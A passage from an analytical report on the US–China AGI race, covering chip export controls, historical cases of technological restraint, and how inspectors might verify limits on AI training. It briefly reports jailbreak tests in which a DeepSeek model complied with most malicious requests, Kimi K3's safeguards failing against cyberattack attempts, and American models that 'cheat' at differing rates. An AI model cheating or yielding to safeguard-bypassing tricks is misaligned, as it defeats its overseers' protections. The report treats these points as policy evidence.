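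The same reasoning gives a very different answer if only one American company stops. If its closest rival is two months behind, has plenty of chips and makes its own discoveries, stopping would delay AGI by about two months. The delay could be shorter if the company's researchers went to work for the rival.

A leader can also pause and then resume before its rivals overtake it. Amodei accepts that democracies could slow down by as much as their lead allows. But Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, found that people in Washington could not tell her how large a lead would be enough. She argues that they overrate China's advantages. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but the extra electricity cannot make up for its lack of advanced chips.

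### Whether China is trying to build AGI

China's leading AI companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's real goal, according to the Chinese edition of The Business Times. In the same article, the finance professor Lin William Cong points to the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A company that only wanted to sell cheap, adequate AI would be unlikely to build such a large model.

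The Chinese government's aims are less clear. It seldom mentions AGI in official statements, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on getting existing AI into factories, services and daily life. The plan's target is 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, though it is not clear what those percentages measure. A *Foreign Policy* article, as summarised by the Azerbaijani news site Minval Politika, compares American fears about China today with the US Air Force's forecast in the 1950s that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960. The forecast was wrong, and it led the United States to speed up its own missile programme.

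American intelligence agencies concluded in their 2026 threat assessment that China aims to replace the United States as the world's leading AI power by 2030, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. This doesn't show that China would build AGI, because a country could become the leading AI power through wide use of ordinary AI. Still, a government that wants AI used widely has little reason to stop its companies from building better models.

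A rival determined to build AGI would still need chips. Chinese companies had avoided American export controls partly by renting chips in other Asian countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the White House said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. China's embassy called such accusations unfounded.

The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases since losing access to such chips. It also reports that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to nine months. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to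 a year or more if it lost access entirely. If other Chinese companies slowed as much, they would be in the bottom row of Table 11.

The rule therefore weakens the claim that China would soon build AGI if America stopped. But the rule could become less effective over time. DeepSeek is already adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and a government cut off from foreign chips has more reason to fund its own.

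### How careful the rival would be

Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. Anthropic's *2028* reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results in 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on them, but the government testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

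Chinese companies take some precautions. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, its next model, for two weeks while security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai then published the weights, and anyone who can download a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns misuse, not whether a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of AGI. A developer with no American rival to beat would have less reason to hurry. The next developer is also likely to be American. American models differ greatly in how often they cheat, so the replacement could be safer or much more dangerous.

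### Whether second place matters

Governments care about who builds AGI first as well as when. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be decisive in war. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that most important inventions have not given the leader a decisive advantage. Some countries had electricity, cars and computers before others, but the rest caught up and the early leaders did not rule them.

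Some of his readers disagreed. One argued that the United States had won a race in car manufacturing and dominated the industry from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included two world wars. In the Second World War, the American army had more trucks than horses, while the German army still depended heavily on horses. Others replied that Germany's early lead in car technology had not helped it much or hurt the United States. They said America had more trucks because it had a larger economy and more oil.

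If AGI is like cars, the country that can run the most copies of it will benefit more than the country that invents it. With five times China's computing power, the United States could run about five times as many copies of an equally efficient system, even if it built its own some months after China did.

A lead of a few months may also be too short to matter militarily. The Cipher Brief argues that it means almost nothing, because armed forces take years to absorb new AI, while Anthropic argues that a government could field a new capability within weeks. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for software than for anything that requires new equipment and training. When Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, the makers of Firefox fixed more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, its government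 could have used those flaws before anyone repaired them, though this advantage would have shrunk as defenders caught up.

The comparison with cars fails if AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI starts to make its research ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader will have made progress that would have taken five years at the old rate. A lead that seems too short to matter today could then become as large as the one Aschenbrenner describes. But Katzke and Futerman argue that AI that improved so quickly would also be the hardest to control.

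### What would settle each point

The gap would be easier to judge if testers could compare the best unreleased models from both countries on private questions. Until then, the most useful figures will be results from private tests in the year after the November chip rule. If Chinese models are still about eight months behind at the end of 2027, their developers need American chips less than the rule's supporters believe.

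Those results could also help separate the effect of chips from that of distillation, because companies depend on the two to different degrees. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips but is struggling with American companies' new defences against distillation. If DeepSeek fell behind as quickly as companies that had relied on rented American chips, distillation would be the more likely cause. If only those companies fell behind, the cause would more likely be chips.

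The best evidence of China's aims would be how it uses its scarce computing power. A government that wanted AGI above all would give most of its best chips to a few companies for training, while one that wanted wide adoption would use them to run existing models for factories and offices. A serious American offer to slow down together would reveal more, since the Chinese government would have to accept it, refuse it or ask for something in return.

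For companies, the most important question is whether rivals change their plans when a leader holds back. Evaluators inside several companies could see whether rivals had brought forward, delayed or kept their training schedules after an announcement like OpenAI's. Release dates cannot show this, because companies choose them months ahead.

Whether second place matters depends mostly on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research. If progress at the leading company accelerates but its rivals still reach each level a few months later, and lose nothing important in the meantime, Alexander's view will look better. If the leader's lead in capability keeps growing and its government can turn that into military power within months, governments will have much stronger reasons to fear coming second.

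## Whether powerful technologies have been held back before, and whether an AI limit could be checked

Governments and scientists have given up or delayed several technologies they could have had. This disproves the claim that people always build a technology if it is useful enough, which often underlies the belief that someone will build AGI whatever the leader does. But the cases most like AGI are among the least encouraging. Rivals have also struggled to trust agreements they could not check, so the prospects for a limit on AI depend partly on whether inspectors could tell what a data centre is being used for.

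### The atomic bomb

The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, and Rotblat asked to leave the project.

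Hardly anyone else resigned. Rotblat found that the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some scientists hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Glover's point that a refusal can influence others applies only if they hear about it, and the security service forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his resignation could not start an argument among them.

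Fear of a rival started the project, which continued after that fear had ended. AI companies that say they are racing because of China could make that claim more credible by stating in advance what evidence about China would make them stop.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to put atomic weapons under international control, described in the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. An international authority would own the facilities and materials needed to make the weapons, and countries that broke the rules would face certain punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the weapons first and enforcement measures afterwards. The United States would not give up its bombs before controls were in place, because it feared the Soviet army in Europe. That December,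 ten countries voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the United States and the Soviet Union continued their bomb programs.

The Baruch Plan faced obstacles besides inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, but in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If Gromyko was right about Stalin's own bomb, no system of inspection could have saved the plan. His claim about Stalin's view of Truman suggests mistrust, which inspection might have reduced.

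### The spread of nuclear weapons

In March 1963, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. They had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that nearly every other invention of the 1940s, including radar and the jet engine, has spread around the world.

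Many countries that considered building nuclear weapons never acquired them. In *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, Bleek counts 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that launched one and 10 that acquired usable weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. Of the 21 that stopped short, 14 did so before launching a programme. Of the 17 that launched one, 59% succeeded. This is discouraging for efforts to hold back AGI, because the leading companies launched their programmes years ago.

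The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 now has 191 members, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Israel, India and Pakistan refused to sign it and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea signed but later withdrew. The Asterisk essay, in an extract republished by Bunk, notes that the treaty cannot explain all the nuclear restraint, since in its early years it lacked effective verification and France and China had not joined.

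Trade in civil nuclear technology also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) argues that a country with nuclear power stations is more likely to be caught if it also works on a bomb, and has more to lose from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit its sites, and suppliers can stop selling to it. A country that relied on foreign AI chips would be similarly exposed, but only while it could not make good ones itself.

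Some critics reject the nuclear comparison. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) objects that AI development is spread across tens of companies and countries, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI is harder to keep from others than nuclear technology is. These objections are strong for ordinary AI but weaker at the frontier, because only the United States and China have companies near it. A more serious difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their bombs, while a limit on AGI would have to restrain the leaders, which the Baruch Plan tried and failed to do.

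### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons. The United States had already given up its own programme in 1969. It lost little by doing so, because it had nuclear weapons and its officials doubted that germ weapons were of much military use.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it in a civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme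 was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. If his superiors believed the same, inspections could have made cheating harder and also removed one of their reasons for it. An AI limit without inspections would invite the same suspicion, and a violator would need far fewer people than the Soviet program did.

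### Genetics

In 1974, a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because these might create dangerous microbes. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk, while still postponing the most dangerous experiments. The American government turned their conclusions into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed them when the feared dangers did not appear.

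Asilomar is a good precedent for pausing until precautions are ready, but not for a lasting ban. The biologists stopped some kinds of research for several months. Funders could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, and other scientists would hear of unusual results. The first big product, human insulin made by bacteria, reached patients in the early 1980s.

The precedent also predates the industry. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

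Restraint on cloning people and modifying their genes has lasted longer. Grace notes that countries barely pursue either, although both could make them more competitive and no agreement binds them all. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The twins' descendants could inherit the changes.

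He Jiankui's editing of human embryos came to light because he revealed it himself, not because an inspector caught him. Laws and the threat of disgrace have kept such cases rare. Keeping violations rare is enough when each one affects a few people, but it might not be enough for AGI, because a single system could endanger everyone.

### Whether the cases are fair, and how large the prize was

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has compiled the largest collection of cases, with about 160 possible examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Those in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that countries planned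 but never built.

This is a fair warning, but a list compiled by searching for cases of restraint cannot show how common restraint is. Many of the cases also have other explanations. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to petrol cars seeming more masculine, but poor batteries may have mattered more. He acknowledges that some projects ended because they looked unworkable or too expensive, and others because of infighting. Valuable inventions can also be delayed without anybody restraining them. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of penicillin mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

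AI Impacts, the research group that Grace co-founded, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back over harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that its researchers have investigated:

- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet, for instance by putting particles in the upper atmosphere, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has stopped even small experiments.
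- **Nuclear power.** Some countries have given up $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and thousands of lives, by banning or heavily restricting it.
- **Vaccine challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought COVID-19 vaccines sooner, saving 100,000 to a million lives and at least $1 trillion. Ethics boards and medical custom stood in the way.

These sums are rough, and they measure gains to society, most of which no single company or country could have kept. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation, and suggests the real temptation could have been anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion.

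By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd, and AGI could bring in far more. None of these cases offered individual companies that much money. A participant in the discussion of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that an AI company can train and release a system within a year and may break even a few years later, much sooner than the builder of a nuclear power station. Maas also says that restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. The first two conditions mostly don't apply to AI, though polls suggest the third may apply more.

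Restraint can also depend on a few people. AI Impacts reports that after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years.

A fairer test would start with technologies that experts at some past date considered both feasible and very valuable, and count how many somebody had built 30 years later. Until someone does this, the history shows that restraint is possible but gives no reliable estimate of how likely it is for AGI. Restraint has failed most often where the military or commercial rewards were strongest.

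### Counting chips and watching data centres

An agreement on AI could limit how much computing power anyone uses to train a model, or forbid some kinds of training. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin School, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concentrate on chips because these are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms. They conclude that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Compliance with detailed limits on AI weapons would still be hard to verify then.

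The first task is to find out who has the chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the American rule of November 2026 requires overseas data centres serving companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. Such records are useful but can be false. In 2024, American officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspect of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. They have inspected its sites and interviewed the businesswoman at the centre of the case, and the investigation is still open.

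Chips could also report their own location. In August 2025, the White House official Michael Kratsios told Bloomberg television that the government was discussing changes to chips or their software for this purpose. China had summoned NVIDIA's representatives the week before to discuss tracking and possible security risks. A tracking device that one country imposes on another looks like spying, but a treaty could let both countries examine the device first.

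Next, inspectors need to watch the sites. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, a data centre with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, and satellites can easily spot its buildings and power lines. One with 1,000 chips is harder to spot because it needs only 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a factory. Inside a declared site, cameras and checks at the gates can show whether anyone is moving chips in or out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that joint monitoring of the gates could be ready in under two years, and cites the American and Soviet inspections under the START nuclear treaty as a precedent.

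Table 12: Ways to check a limit on AI

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and intelligence | Large data centres and power supplies | In use |
| Sales records and customer checks | Who buys or rents chips | In use, but smugglers evade them |
| Location tracking | Where each chip is | Under discussion |
| Joint cameras and gate checks | Whether chips enter or leave a site | Possible within about two years |
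| Inspectors and interviews with staff | What a site is for | Possible soon, but unreliable alone |
| Monitors on network cables | What work the chips are doing | Early trials |
| New monitoring features inside chips | The same, in more detail | Several years away |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could examine a few randomly chosen racks of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. If a data centre's owner had altered 100 of its 10,000 racks, inspectors who checked 300 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered rack. If the owner had altered only ten, the chance would fall to 26%.

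People inside AI companies can report what instruments miss, and embedded evaluators would be well placed to do so. But China's rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms without giving any independent outsider a continuing role in a laboratory, according to The Indian Express's *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

Whistleblowers are less dependable than they seem. If each of 1,000 people on a secret project had a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 63%. But Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, employed many times that number and kept most of its secrets for about 15 years, because its scientists had few safe ways to speak out. Secrecy would be easier still if AI did most of the research, since a project with 50 people instead of 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of exposure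 each year under the same assumptions.

### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors could know that a data centre contains 100,000 chips without knowing whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Training has traditionally kept thousands of chips in constant communication, while answering questions needs only small groups. This difference is becoming less clear because models now learn partly by practising on problems, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' questions.

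The country under inspection will not want to hand over its models and data. Harack and colleagues propose a way round this:

1. Equipment in the data centre records a short code for the software, data and model that the chips are using. The code does not reveal them, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
2. The owner later sends encrypted copies to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and both guard.
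3. Computers there confirm that the copies match the codes and test whether the work broke any rules.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Some leading chips can already produce such codes. Adding new features to chips would take years, and nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Devices attached to network cables are simpler, so both countries could help make them, perhaps within months. But the codes cover only the work the equipment records, so inspectors would still have to make sure the site had no other chips or cables.

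Engineers have begun testing tools for checking limits on AI. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government in July 2026 to support such work. Amodo is testing its network devices on a rack of NVIDIA chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its equipment and publish the results, including failures. Both firms stand to gain if governments buy these tools, and a treaty would have to cover millions of chips, far more than the few racks used in a trial.

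### Better algorithms, hidden sites and secrets

Better algorithms would help secret data centres catch up and make a fixed limit on declared ones obsolete. If the computing needed for a given model halves each year, a limit equivalent to 100,000 chips would have to fall to 12,500 after three years and about 3,100 after five to keep blocking that model. Governments could lower the limit on a schedule, but it would eventually cover ordinary businesses and powerful gaming computers. Chip-based verification therefore suits a slowdown of a few years much better than a permanent ban. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which this kind of verification could support if the equipment is ready in time.

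Small sites are hard to find, and Harack and colleagues assume that developers could train a large model across many of them with little loss of efficiency. The best way to address this is to track chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make advanced ones. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). China objects to such exclusive groups and would probably not accept their records as proof of America's compliance.

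Even good records would miss some chips. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, 20,000 would be missing. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips to train its V3 model in 2024, so the missing chips could run ten such projects at once. That model is far behind today's best, and a secret project would fall further behind if it could not use the large sites. A treaty can still work if some chips are hidden, as long as they are too few to build AGI before anyone finds them.

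Secrecy has delayed arms control before. The Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for much of the Cold War, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies. Better verification later helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. Satellite images could show missile silos, but they cannot show what a chip is computing, so an AI agreement would need intrusive checks from the start.

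The neutral data centre is a promising answer to this problem, but it would be an exceptionally valuable target for spies, and nobody has built one. Until the equipment works, inspectors could use a cruder method. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would confirm that the chips stayed off. This would reveal almost nothing about anyone's models, but the owners would lose the income from those chips.

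An inspectorate would also need first-rate AI researchers, because inspectors who have never trained a large model would not know enough to recognise new threats. The American report behind the Baruch Plan made the same argument about a nuclear body concerned only with enforcement, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

### What a successful test would look like

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out whether they could verify a limit on nuclear tests. The United States and China could run a similar experiment for AI. Each would let the other's inspectors monitor one commercial data centre, where a local team would sometimes try to hide a forbidden training run. The two countries have not yet done anything close to this.

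If the inspectors caught all 29 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of similar attempts. They would also have to raise few false alarms. If each of 1,000 data centres had a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm on any given day, there would be about one a day, and each could start a diplomatic quarrel. A second team should try to steal models through the monitoring equipment, and the equipment should prevent the theft.

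The inspectors would have to detect violations quickly. With rivals only months apart, a method that took six months to expose a violation would leave the other side little time to respond. The two governments would also need to agree in advance on what each could do once a violation was confirmed, a question Baruch and Gromyko never settled.
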